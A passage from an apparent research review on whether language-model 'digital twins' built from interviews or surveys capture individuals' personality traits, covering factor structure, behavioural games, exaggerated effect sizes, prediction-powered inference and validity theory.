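A second data set, from 702 Americans who answered a different Big Five questionnaire during the COVID-19 pandemic, gave a somewhat better result. Fewer than half of the items had different loadings. But the participants' own answers did not form five clean clusters, and Zhang and Ma had to remove items to compare the two groups. The sample was also about a third as large, which makes differences in loadings harder to detect.

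Traits can also correlate differently in demographic twins than in real people. Among the people in Twin-2K-500, openness has almost no correlation with a strong sense of duty to family and group (−0.04). When the models inferred openness from demographic facts, the correlation was between −0.27 and −0.29. This is probably because the models inferred low openness from facts such as religion and political views, which also predict a sense of duty.

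Adjusting the scores afterwards solves only some of these problems. Zhang and Ma used a sample of participants to estimate how much the twins' average answer to each item differed from the human average, then corrected the other twins' answers. This removed most of the difference in average trait scores but hardly changed the correlations across people. Forcing the twins' answers to have the same distribution as the participants' made the item correlations worse.

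### From one questionnaire to others

A model that captures how traits relate to each other should be able to predict a person's answers to one questionnaire from their answers to another. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave several language models the Big Five answers of 816 people and had the models answer nine other psychological scales as those people. The correlations between scales in the simulated answers closely followed the human pattern, with an $R^2$ above 0.88. This was much better than predictions based on the similarity of the scales' wording, and close to the results of machine learning models trained on the data.

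An $R^2$ for correlations between scales doesn't measure how well a language model predicts individuals' traits, so it doesn't establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that models can predict them precisely. Suppose three pairs of scales correlate 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in people, and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 in the simulated answers. The $R^2$ is 1, although every simulated correlation is twice the real one.

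The correlations between simulated scales, like the averages, would stay the same if people's simulated twins were swapped among them. Stojanov's similar test did score individuals, and adding people's Big Five scores helped only modestly.

How the language models reached their answers is more relevant to whether they use traits. Liu and colleagues studied the reasoning the models wrote out before answering. The models first turned the Big Five answers into a short description of the person's personality, then used it to answer the new scales. The language models relied on the same traits as the trained machine learning models but did not distinguish between more and less informative items within a trait.

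That resembles how a psychologist averages items into a trait score. Adding the descriptions to the original scores also improved the predictions, so the descriptions seem to capture how traits combine. The written reasoning may not fully reflect how a model produces its answers, but in this case the two are at least consistent.

Hsu, Chou and Chen, in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, examined models' internal workings as well as their answers. They gave 272 people's answers to one scale to 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which then predicted the same people's answers to six other scales. The correlations between scales followed the same pattern in the models' predictions as in the human answers, but they were stronger, even after the human correlations were corrected for noise.

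The correction doesn't rule out the best-guess explanation. It removes the effect of noise, but people also differ in stable ways that the first scale doesn't reveal. If a model predicts several scales from one and leaves out these differences, its predictions will be more closely related to each other than people's true scores are.

Hsu and colleagues then examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In the larger models trained to follow instructions, they found directions in these activations that correspond to psychological constructs, arranged in a way that matches how the constructs are related. They did not find this arrangement in base models, which have only learned to predict text.

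The 14 models seem to represent psychological constructs internally. Models that more clearly represented how these constructs are related tended to exaggerate the correlations between scales more in the people they simulated ($r$ = 0.68), and model size did not explain this.

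## Tests against behaviour and experimental effects

Nearly all the tests so far compare a twin's answers with the person's. But a trait score should also help predict what the person does, and so should a twin that has captured the trait.

### Games for real money

Participants in the interview study by Park and colleagues also played economic games, with a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their choices. In the dictator game, a player divides money with a stranger. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return, and participants made the choice in both roles. A public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma tested whether they would cooperate at a cost to themselves. That gives five choices per person, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

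| Predictor | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.39 |
| Sample mean for everyone | 0.28 |
| Demographic persona | 0.27 |
| Self-written persona | 0.27 |
| Interview persona | 0.28 |
| Survey persona | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey | 0.29 |
| Participants two weeks later | 0.21 |

The differences between the five kinds of twin are small enough to be due to chance. Two hours of interviewing and hundreds of survey answers did not improve the predictions.

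The within-person correlations fell from 0.56 for demographic twins to between 0.45 and 0.50 for twins with interviews, survey answers or both. These correlations mostly reflect how much money people give in each game, so the drop doesn't show that the twins with more information were worse at telling generous people from selfish ones. The correlation across people within each game would measure that.

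Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves and what they value, but not how those values turn into choices when money or reputation is at stake. Someone who sounds generous in an interview may give mainly when others are watching. They propose asking people how they would divide money, or adding records of their behaviour to the persona.

Another explanation is that the model has its own bias in how it plays. Park and colleagues measured how far average choices leaned toward the choice that earns the player the most. The score was 0.042 for demographic twins and 0.043 for combined twins, compared with 0.013 for participants. Such a bias makes predictions less accurate for nearly everyone, however much information the persona contains. Fine-tuning didn't fix the problem either, and pushed the model toward giving too much.

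The games may also measure traits poorly. A single choice, like a single questionnaire item, is noisy and partly reflects influences specific to that game. If general generosity correlated 0.3 with the choice in one game, and choices were normally distributed, twins that captured everyone's generosity exactly would still have an average error of about 0.27, barely better than predicting the sample mean for everyone. Twins could therefore fail this test even if they had captured the trait. Researchers could check this by testing how well participants' own agreeableness scores predict their choices. If those scores hardly help, the twins' agreeableness scores can't be expected to help either.

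### Answers that are too rational

Twins also know more than the people they simulate. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports that they tended to show perfect knowledge on the mega-study's questions with objectively correct answers. They did better than people on questions about quantitative intuition, and were more likely to consider how their choice of what to watch online would affect future recommendations.

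The twins also did not show two well-known quirks of human choice. In the attraction effect, adding a clearly inferior version of a product makes the better version more popular. In the compromise effect, people favour an option because it lies between two extremes. The twins did show a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a new one. The researchers suspect that the model had learned the classic result from its training text.

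Zhang and Ma tested whether language models could reproduce 16 reasoning effects in Twin-2K-500, using the participants' own results as the benchmark. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of them, two older DeepSeek models 7 each, Qwen 2.5 Max and gpt-oss-120b 6 each, and Gemma 4 5.

A model's knowledge can prevent it from reproducing the human anchoring effect. People who see an arbitrary number before estimating how many African countries there are tend to give estimates close to that number, but Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. In another task, the best strategy is always to bet on the likelier outcome. All the models did this, compared with only 30% of people. In a scenario where a vaccine carries a small risk of its own, about 45% of people typically refuse it, while refusal rates for five of the models ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%.

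Some effects persisted. All the models rated a person as less likely to be an engineer when the group contained 30 engineers instead of 70, though several often just repeated the stated proportion. Biases that depend on a typical description were also more likely to persist, such as judging that Linda, who is described as outspoken, is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

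Zhang and Ma offer several possible causes. Training a model to be helpful and correct may suppress the intuitive mistake, and a model that favours the most probable continuation tends to give the standard answer. They suggest replacing real facts with invented ones, so that the model has nothing to retrieve, and comparing models before and after instruction training. The same causes could explain some of the over-rational play in the economic games.

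How much this matters for traits depends on whether the twins still differ from one another. If every twin answers correctly, their answers can't distinguish people who are good with numbers from people who aren't. But twins that score too high on average can still rank people partly correctly. In the mega-study, correlations across people were higher than average for outcomes related to cognitive skills. They were lower for outcomes where one answer was more socially desirable, which is a concern for traits such as honesty or generosity.

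Reproducing biases and inferring personality also seem to be separate abilities. Gemma 4 reproduced the fewest effects, yet it was the best of the four models Zhang and Ma tested at inferring the Big Five traits.

### Effects that are too large

Park and colleagues also repeated five published experiments on participants and twins. One tested whether people judge a harm to be worse when it was intended, and another whether having power makes people less trusting. The standard measure of such an effect is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average answers in two conditions divided by the spread of answers within them.

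The twins exaggerated the effects. The median ratio of simulated to human effect size was 8.2 for demographic twins, 5.8 for twins with self-written personas, 5.5 for survey twins, 5.2 for interview twins and 4.9 for combined twins.

Part of the exaggeration arises because twins' answers vary too little, which makes the denominator of $d$ too small. But on the GSS, demographic twins' answers had 70% of the human spread, which would inflate an effect by a factor of only 1.4. Unless the twins varied far less in the experiments, most of the exaggeration must come from answers that differ too much between conditions.

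Inflated effects can lead researchers who use twins to plan a study to recruit too few people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, a researcher needs about 390 people per condition. If twins inflate that effect 4.9 times, the same calculation gives fewer than 20.

The twins were much better at predicting which effects would be large. Across the five experiments, the effect sizes from the combined twins correlated 0.92 with the human ones, but with so few experiments the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to nearly 1.

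Twins can show a significant effect where people show none. The experiment with the smallest human effect tested whether dehumanizing people makes others more willing to harm them. The effect among participants was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Demographic twins showed a significant effect of 0.23, and survey twins showed a significant effect in the opposite direction, −0.16. Interview twins and combined twins, like the participants, showed no significant effect.

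### Why a correct average effect says nothing about Anna

Swapping twins within conditions showed that a correct average effect is no evidence that the twins capture differences between individuals. The model may have predicted the effect from the description of the experiment alone.

Researchers also cannot check how strongly a particular person reacted, because each participant sees only one version of the experiment. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* that a twin can go through both versions, but there is no difference between the person's own answers to compare with the twin's. Researchers can still check whether twins predict who answers higher or lower than others in the same condition.

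Wang and colleagues did this in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* for 12 experiments in Twin-2K-500, using the twins that Toubia and colleagues had built with GPT-4.1-mini. Five of the 12 show how little the two kinds of success have to do with each other:

| Experiment | Effect in people ($d$) | Effect in twins ($d$) | Correlation within conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the same outcome as a gain or a loss | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
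| Selling price compared with buying price | 1.68 | 1.35 | 0.072 |
| Judging one's own side more leniently | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 |
| Preferring to save a larger share of a group | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |

The twins' average framing effect was close to the human one, but their responses contained essentially no information about individuals. The highest correlation came from an experiment in which the twins' average effect went in the opposite direction to the human effect.

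The median correlation across all the experiments was 0.028, and 10 of the 12 correlations were below 0.10. Noise in people's answers can't account for this, because even if their reliability were only 0.5, correcting for it would raise the median to just 0.04.

### Replacing some of the people

A low correlation within conditions also limits how many human participants twins can replace. Wang and colleagues asked whether researchers could survey fewer people and make up the difference with twins, without biasing the result. They used prediction-powered inference, which takes the average answer of many twins and corrects it by the average difference between people's answers and their twins' answers in a smaller human sample.

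Their version also multiplies the twins' answers by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so that poor predictions count for less. With $N$ twins and a separate sample of $n$ people, the variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{\lambda^2\,\text{Var}(\hat Y)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(Y-\lambda\hat Y)}{n}$$

More twins shrink the first term, which almost vanishes when $N$ is very large. The second term depends on how much people's answers still vary after subtracting the weighted predictions. If the correlation across people is $\rho$ and $\lambda$ takes its best value, the predictions account for $\rho^2$ of the variance in people's answers. The second term becomes

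$$\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,\text{Var}(Y)}{n}$$

so the gain is $\rho^2$. No number of extra twins can make it larger.

Fixing the weight $\lambda$ at 1 would raise the estimate's variance by 60% if the twins varied as much as people do and correlated 0.2 with them. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the twins and gives the ordinary average of the people surveyed.

Suppose a study has recruited only 90% of its planned participants, and its researchers want twins to make up for the missing 10%. The twins would have to reduce the variance by 10%, which requires a correlation of at least 0.316. The highest correlation in the 12 experiments was 0.260, which could reduce the variance by at most 6.7%, equivalent to surveying 7% more people.

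Wang and colleagues simulated this shortfall 500 times for each experiment at its actual size, and the twins never provided enough information to make up for the missing 10%. In simulations of a smaller study, with 114 of 128 planned participants, the method seemed feasible in 17.8% of runs for the best experiment and in at most 3% for any other. These rates are probably too high, because a correlation estimated from 114 people is sometimes inflated by chance. The runs that seemed feasible reduced the variance by only 2.9% on average, when they needed a reduction of about 11%.

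The twins' personas contain little that bears on tasks like anchoring, so Wang and colleagues added a study where they expected a person's background to matter more. In 2020, Moore-Berg and colleagues had asked 1,056 Democrats and Republicans how warmly they felt toward each party and how human they considered its members, and then how they thought the other party would answer. Each side believed the other to be about twice as negative as it really was. Wang and colleagues had six models answer for these people:

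| Model | Average error in the size of the exaggeration | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23.3 | 0.222 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.8 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15.8 | 0.187 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.0 | 0.195 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 69.4 | 0.111 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4 | 0.017 |

The correlations were higher than in most of the 12 experiments but still small, and the largest reduction in variance was 6.9%. The models also predicted the averages poorly. People exaggerated by an average of 30 points across the study's four comparisons, so assuming no exaggeration would have been more accurate than three of the six models.

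This test favours the models less than Wang and colleagues suggest when they call it deliberately favourable. They calculated the correlations within each party, so knowing someone's party couldn't raise them. The models had to distinguish between people in the same party, without the records of hundreds of answers per person that are available in Twin-2K-500. The result is therefore better evidence about twins with short profiles than about the best available twins.

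Twins should improve precision more for trait scores. The interview twins' Big Five scores correlate 0.56 with participants' own, so they account for about 31% of the variance. Adding enough such twins to a survey would make its estimate of average extraversion as precise as surveying about 46% more people. But each extra twin requires a recorded interview. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys, while a ten-item extraversion scale takes a minute or two. Using twins therefore saves resources only if researchers reuse the same interviews for many other questions.

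### Behaviour outside the laboratory

Kutzner and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that simulates survey respondents, write that, as far as they know, researchers have checked simulated people's behaviour only against laboratory tasks and economic games. People's behaviour in such games is only moderately related to what they do elsewhere, so even a simulation that matches how a person plays may not match what that person does outside the game.

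Kutzner and colleagues expect twins to act in line with what they say, whereas people often don't, especially when acting takes money or effort. The researchers cite a study in which belief in misinformation and willingness to share it were almost perfectly related in simulated respondents but only moderately related in humans. A twin with the right trait score could therefore still overestimate how much the trait affects a person's behaviour.

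The closest thing to a real-world test uses records of online shopping. *OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to record how 51 people shopped on Amazon over four weeks. Participants also completed a survey on their personality and shopping habits, and could choose to give a 20-minute interview. Four models then predicted each action from the person's earlier actions in that session and the page the person was viewing.

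GPT-4.1 predicted 21.5% of actions exactly with the persona and 22.1% without it. The persona didn't raise exact accuracy for any of the other three models either. It made GPT-4.1 slightly better at predicting the type of action, but worse at predicting whether a session would end in a purchase.

These models date from 2025. The next click is also an odd thing to predict from personality, because it depends mostly on what is on the page and is sometimes close to random. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) found an accuracy of about 12% for two models on other shopping records, and noted that even the same person might not repeat some of their actions. A trait should show up in totals over many sessions, such as how often someone reads reviews before buying. The *OPeRA* data could support only an imprecise test of this, because with 51 people, an observed correlation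 of 0.3 would be compatible with true values from about 0.03 to 0.53.

Past behaviour may predict people's actions better than a personality profile does. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) compares personas inferred from people's browsing with personas based on interviews, demographics and personality tests. The inferred personas predicted actions as well or better on most measures. The researchers suggest that Big Five scores may be more useful for explaining broad attitudes than specific actions. However, the inferred personas gave poor estimates of some traits and were consistently wrong about emotional stability. So a model can predict what someone will do next without a good estimate of their personality.

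No published study seems to have compared twins with ratings by friends, relatives or colleagues. Such a test would be valuable because twins are based almost entirely on what people say about themselves. If Ben thinks he is outgoing but his friends disagree, a twin that reproduces his questionnaire answers has captured his self-image, which may differ from how outgoing he actually is.

A simple test would compare the twins' scores with friends' ratings. Suppose people's own extraversion scores correlate 0.5 with their friends' ratings and 0.56 with their twins' scores. If the twins reflected only self-image, their scores should correlate about 0.5 × 0.56, or 0.28, with the friends' ratings. A clearly higher correlation would mean that the twins' scores reflected something about extraversion that people's own questionnaire answers miss.

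## The case against trait recovery in principle, and the replies

Some critics argue that a twin's trait score could agree closely with a person's own score and still not measure the trait. If they are right, higher correlations between the two scores won't be enough to show that the twin captures the trait. Several of their arguments start from a theory of validity, meaning a theory of what it takes for a test to measure what it is supposed to measure.

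### Does a twin need to have the trait?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Correlation isn't enough, so a tape measure wouldn't measure extraversion even if taller people happened to be more extraverted.

The argument against twins adds the premise that a language model has no traits or attitudes. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "Mao Zedong was...". Lin writes that a model completes it with words that are likely to follow and has no opinion of Mao. If a model has no extraversion either, extraversion can't cause its answers, so the score it produces for Anna isn't a measurement of extraversion.

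But the extraversion being measured is Anna's, and a model can measure it without being extraverted itself. According to *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think* (2017), a blog post about the theory, a measuring device needs physical features that the trait causes and that people can read off. Anna's extraversion influenced what she told the interviewer, and the transcript influences her twin's answers. A friend who fills in a questionnaire about Anna measures her extraversion in much the same way, even if the friend is shy.

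*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by Borsboom and his colleagues, supports this reply. It argues that when a test measures differences between people, the causal relation between trait and score doesn't apply to the individual person. Differences in extraversion must cause differences in people's scores, but the twin doesn't have to go through the same steps as Anna. A successful twin could therefore measure how Anna differs from Ben without explaining how extraversion works in Anna.

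The reply holds only if the trait shaped the persona. Being extraverted doesn't change anyone's age or sex, so twins given only those facts fail this causal condition even if their scores correlate with people's own. Twins built from interviews may meet it only partly. Anna's twin may score high because she described organizing a street party, or because the model associates her age with being outgoing. To tell which, researchers could replace the sociable episodes in her transcript with neutral ones and change nothing else. The further the twin's score falls, the more it depended on those episodes.

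### The right scores from the wrong process

Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 theory requires more than one causal path, because a construct gets its meaning from its whole nomological net. In 1983 the psychologist Susan Embretson distinguished construct representation, which concerns the processes that produce the answers, from nomothetic span, which concerns how the scores relate to other differences between people. Zhang and Ma apply both requirements to twins and conclude that the processes behind the answers and the relations between the scores must be humanlike, as well as the answers themselves.

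Current twins do not reproduce the relations well, often making them too strong. Zhang and Ma examined the processes by comparing the words that people and three language models associate with the same cues, including terms from a Big Five questionnaire. People and models shared fewer than half of the words in the resulting networks. The models' words formed clusters that were more similar to the human ones than expected by chance, but people's associations better predicted how pleasant or concrete a word seems. The models were small and old, and they answered without a persona. The result shows that a model can organize the vocabulary of personality differently from people, but it does not show that the model misjudges anyone's personality.

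Someone who only needs predictions can reply that the process doesn't matter. A travel company that wants to know who would enjoy a group tour needs scores that predict enjoyment, however they are produced. Lin uses the example of digital and mechanical clocks, which tell the same time by different mechanisms, to warn that matching results don't prove matching mechanisms. But the example also supports this reply, because people can rely on a clock without knowing how it works.

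However, two mechanisms that give the same answers under some conditions can give different answers under others. A model might infer extraversion from how often someone goes to church, which could work for American adults but mislead elsewhere. The reply therefore holds for uses similar to those on which researchers tested the twins, but not for research into how traits work, because that research studies the process itself.

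The two theories can also disagree about whether the same twins measure traits. Twins built from demographic facts might reproduce the relations between traits across a population even though nobody's extraversion influenced the twins' scores. Such twins would meet one of Embretson's requirements, but on the causal account their scores wouldn't be measurements.

### Changing one fact changes others

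In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) show that changing one variable in a simulated experiment can also change what the model assumes about others. They gave GPT-4o-mini the price of a grocery product, varying it from zero to twice the regular price, and asked the model to fill in other details. When the price was higher, the model also assumed that the customer had paid more last time and that competing products cost more. In a real experiment with random prices, neither would depend on the price. As prices rose, human participants became less willing to buy, while simulated customers implausibly became more willing at first and then less.

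The model treats the price as a clue about the situation, as it often is in real life. Researchers want the probability of a purchase when they set the price themselves, written with $do$, but the model may give the probability when a customer happens to find that price:

$$P(\text{purchase} \mid do(\text{price})) \neq P(\text{purchase} \mid \text{price})$$

The same prompt fits both questions, which have different answers, so no model can get both right. Gui and Toubia therefore expect the problem to persist as models improve.

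Zhang and Ma extend the argument to personas. Writing "65 years old" into a persona may also bring in retirement, health or income, so the twin's score no longer reflects age alone.

Inferring a persona's unstated attributes from its stated ones is a mistake when estimating the effect of changing one attribute, but it is a sound way to predict what a real person is like. Suppose retiring makes people 0.1 points less extraverted, but retired people score 0.4 points lower than working people, mostly because they are older. A researcher takes a short persona that doesn't mention age and changes "employed" to "retired". If the model lowers the score by 0.4 points, it exaggerates the effect of retiring fourfold. But if the persona describes a real retired person of unknown age, lowering the score by 0.4 points is the best available guess.

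This problem therefore arises for twins of real people when researchers edit the record, for instance to ask how Anna would answer if she lost her job, or when the question itself varies, as the prices did.

Gui and Toubia examined the second situation with Twin-2K-500 participants, who had taken the same pricing study. They started with 14 demographic facts about each person and gradually added measures such as risk aversion, numeracy and the Big Five, until the persona contained 30 variables. The error in the predicted share of buyers fell, then rose. Gui and Toubia suspect that the model overweights whatever the prompt mentions. In a separate test, when they told the model a competing product's price, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never otherwise.

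To correct for this, they told the model that the price was random. This reduced the error for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. Trait questionnaires need this correction less, because everyone answers the same statements. The confounding argument is therefore strong against simulated experiments and invented people, but weak against estimating a real person's extraversion from their record.

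### Handing back a trait that someone already measured

Twins recover traits best when their personas contain answers to closely related questionnaires, so this recovery can be criticized as circular. Those answers already measure, or nearly measure, the trait, so a model that uses them to fill in another questionnaire recovers little new information.

The objection is most serious for conscientiousness. Zhang and Ma's personas include a second conscientiousness scale, and a researcher could have ranked people almost as well as the model did by scoring that scale by hand. The objection matters less for extraversion, because no other questionnaire in the record measures it closely.

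Researchers can answer this objection by withholding the related items from the twins. Without those items, the best twins still ranked people fairly well on three of the five traits. Interviews also contain few self-ratings for twins to repeat, so twins can do more than copy people's answers.

Testing twins on withheld items can't rule out that they capture only people's self-image, because the same person supplies both the persona and the questionnaire answers. A longer persona or a better model would only reproduce that self-image more faithfully, so ruling this out requires evidence from someone else, such as friends' ratings.

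### Reactions to questions nobody has asked

Ahn and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why twins miss most of the stable signal in people's answers, one that would apply to any model. Their argument has three premises:

1. Most of what is stable in a person's answers is specific to particular questions. Someone may like jazz more than most people do but dislike cilantro.
2. A persona can help to predict such a reaction only if something in it relates to the question.
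3. No record contains a person's answer to a question that nobody has asked them.

A richer persona therefore helps only where the added detail is relevant to the question, and the model will still be unable to predict many of the person's reactions.

The premises are plausible, but they concern single answers. A trait shows up across many questions, so it can be inferred from the answers to others. Suppose 30% of the variance in answers to an item comes from a trait, 30% from stable quirks and 40% from noise. A twin that captured everyone's trait level exactly but none of their quirks would miss half of the stable variance in each answer and correlate 0.55 with the answers (the square root of 0.3). If the quirks and noise are unrelated across items, averaging ten such items cuts their variance from 70 to 7 and leaves the trait's at 30. The twin would then correlate $\sqrt{30/37}$, or 0.90,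 with people's average scores.

This reply assumes that a person's answers have something in common, which is less certain for political attitudes than for personality. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that only a minority of people may hold coherent views on social and political issues. For everyone else, knowing one attitude may not help to predict another, and there may be no general outlook for a twin to recover.

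The same person may also answer the same question differently on different occasions. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) proposes that over long periods a simulation should match the range of responses a person might give in a situation, not one particular response. Brunet compares this to predicting the climate instead of the weather. For Anna's answer to a statement about parties, the target might be a 20% chance of a 3, a 50% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 5. This approach suits traits well, because a trait makes some answers more likely without fixing any of them. But researchers can observe only a few of a person's possible answers and must estimate the rest.

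### Research without the people

Other critics worry more about how researchers will use a twin's score than about what it means. One of the fallacies Lin describes in *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* is treating agreement with human data as an explanation of how people think. Another is treating an identity as an essence, for instance by telling a model to answer as a "Black woman", as if all Black women behaved alike. Lin recommends describing a person's circumstances and experiences instead. An interview does this far better than a list of demographic facts, although even twins built from interviews rely too heavily on political ideology.

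The last fallacy is to substitute model data for human evidence. Lin argues that because researchers can't assume a model's answers represent the people under study, they need human answers to check them, which undermines the reason for replacing people.

Crockett and Messeri (2025), in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, warn that simulated participants could narrow research while making its findings seem more general than they are. A reply, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, calls their critique "correct but incomplete". It distinguishes using models to replace participants from using them, with checks against human data, to make research with diverse groups easier.

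Twins of real people don't fully fit either group. Each twin requires a person who has given an interview or completed a survey, so twins can't represent people researchers have never reached. But they could still narrow research. Hullman and colleagues expect researchers to be drawn to questions that suit language models, such as surveys with tightly specified answers. Extraversion might then come to mean whatever such surveys measure.

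Hullman and colleagues also provide rules that help with Lin's dilemma. They object to what they call heuristic validation, the common practice of showing that a model agrees with people in one study and then trusting it in others. In one large test they describe, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from a set of published experiments, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

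Drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, they set two conditions for using model answers as if they were human. The first is that the model must not have been trained on the questions researchers want to generalize to. Big Five items have long been public, so good results on them may overstate how well twins would do on a new scale. Researchers can address this by defining a complete set of questions and testing a random sample of it. With Twin-2K-500, they could test twins on a random selection of its 26 personality-related constructs and generalize to the rest, though not to constructs outside the list.

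The second condition is that the model's errors must not distort the quantity under study, even if they are small or average out to zero. Suppose working people are 0.1 points more extraverted than retired people. The twins overestimate working people by 0.1 points and underestimate retired people by 0.1 points, so with equal numbers of each their average error is zero. But the difference between the groups comes out as 0.3, three times too large. For a regression on one variable $Z$, such as working or retired, the bias in the estimated effect is

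$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{Cov}(Z, \varepsilon)}{\text{Var}(Z)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the twin's error. In one simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, answers that were 90% accurate produced an estimate that was off by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Researchers can confirm the second condition only if they have the human answers that the model was supposed to replace, which leads back to Lin's dilemma. Hullman and colleagues recommend asking only a sample of people and using their answers to correct the model's. Prediction-powered inference is one way to do this. Another is to estimate the average error $\hat b(x)$ for people with characteristics $x$ and subtract it from each twin's score:

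$$\hat Y_{\text{corrected}} = \hat Y - \hat b(x)$$

In the example, the correction lowers the scores of working people's twins by 0.1 and raises those of retired people's twins by 0.1, so the difference between the groups is correct. But if Anna's twin is wrong for reasons specific to Anna, the correction doesn't fix its score. These methods can support valid conclusions about how traits differ between groups or relate to other things, but not about a particular person's trait.

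The gains so far are also modest. In one study, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions.

### What better models and more data could change

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic and describe the obstacles to simulating people as "tractable challenges". For poor performance in unfamiliar situations, *Position* recommends simulating latent features and reassessing as models improve. It also points out that most studies have used only a fraction of the available methods for making simulations more accurate. This optimism is justified for some of the obstacles to recovering traits but not for others:

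| Obstacle | Would a better model help? | Would more data about the person help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't use all the information in the record | Yes, though newer models have brought only modest gains | Not by itself |
| The record reveals little about the trait | Only until the model uses everything in it | Yes, if the data relate to the trait |
| A reaction is specific to a question nobody has asked | Very little | Only if the data relate to that question |
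| The model produces answers by a different process from people | Perhaps, if it works differently and not just more accurately | Probably not |
| The prompt fits two different questions | No, the prompt must be clearer | No |
| The persona already contains the trait | No, researchers must withhold the related answers | No |
| Nobody knows whether the twins' errors distort a new result | No, researchers need human answers to check | No |

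One argument, if correct, would rule out human simulation as a whole, even with better models. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* argues that learning humanlike cognition from data is computationally intractable, meaning the computation needed grows too fast for any realistic computer. It concludes that any model people build in the short run is a "decoy" that seems human only until someone tests it rigorously. Lin similarly cites a result that no efficient algorithm could make a system behave like humans under all circumstances.

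Even if this argument is correct, it counts only against building a complete replacement for a person. Estimating a trait is a much smaller task. A friend can tell that Anna is more outgoing than Ben without being able to reproduce everything either of them would say. A problem that is intractable in general can also still have useful approximations in ordinary cases. Interview twins already rank people on the Big Five much better than chance.
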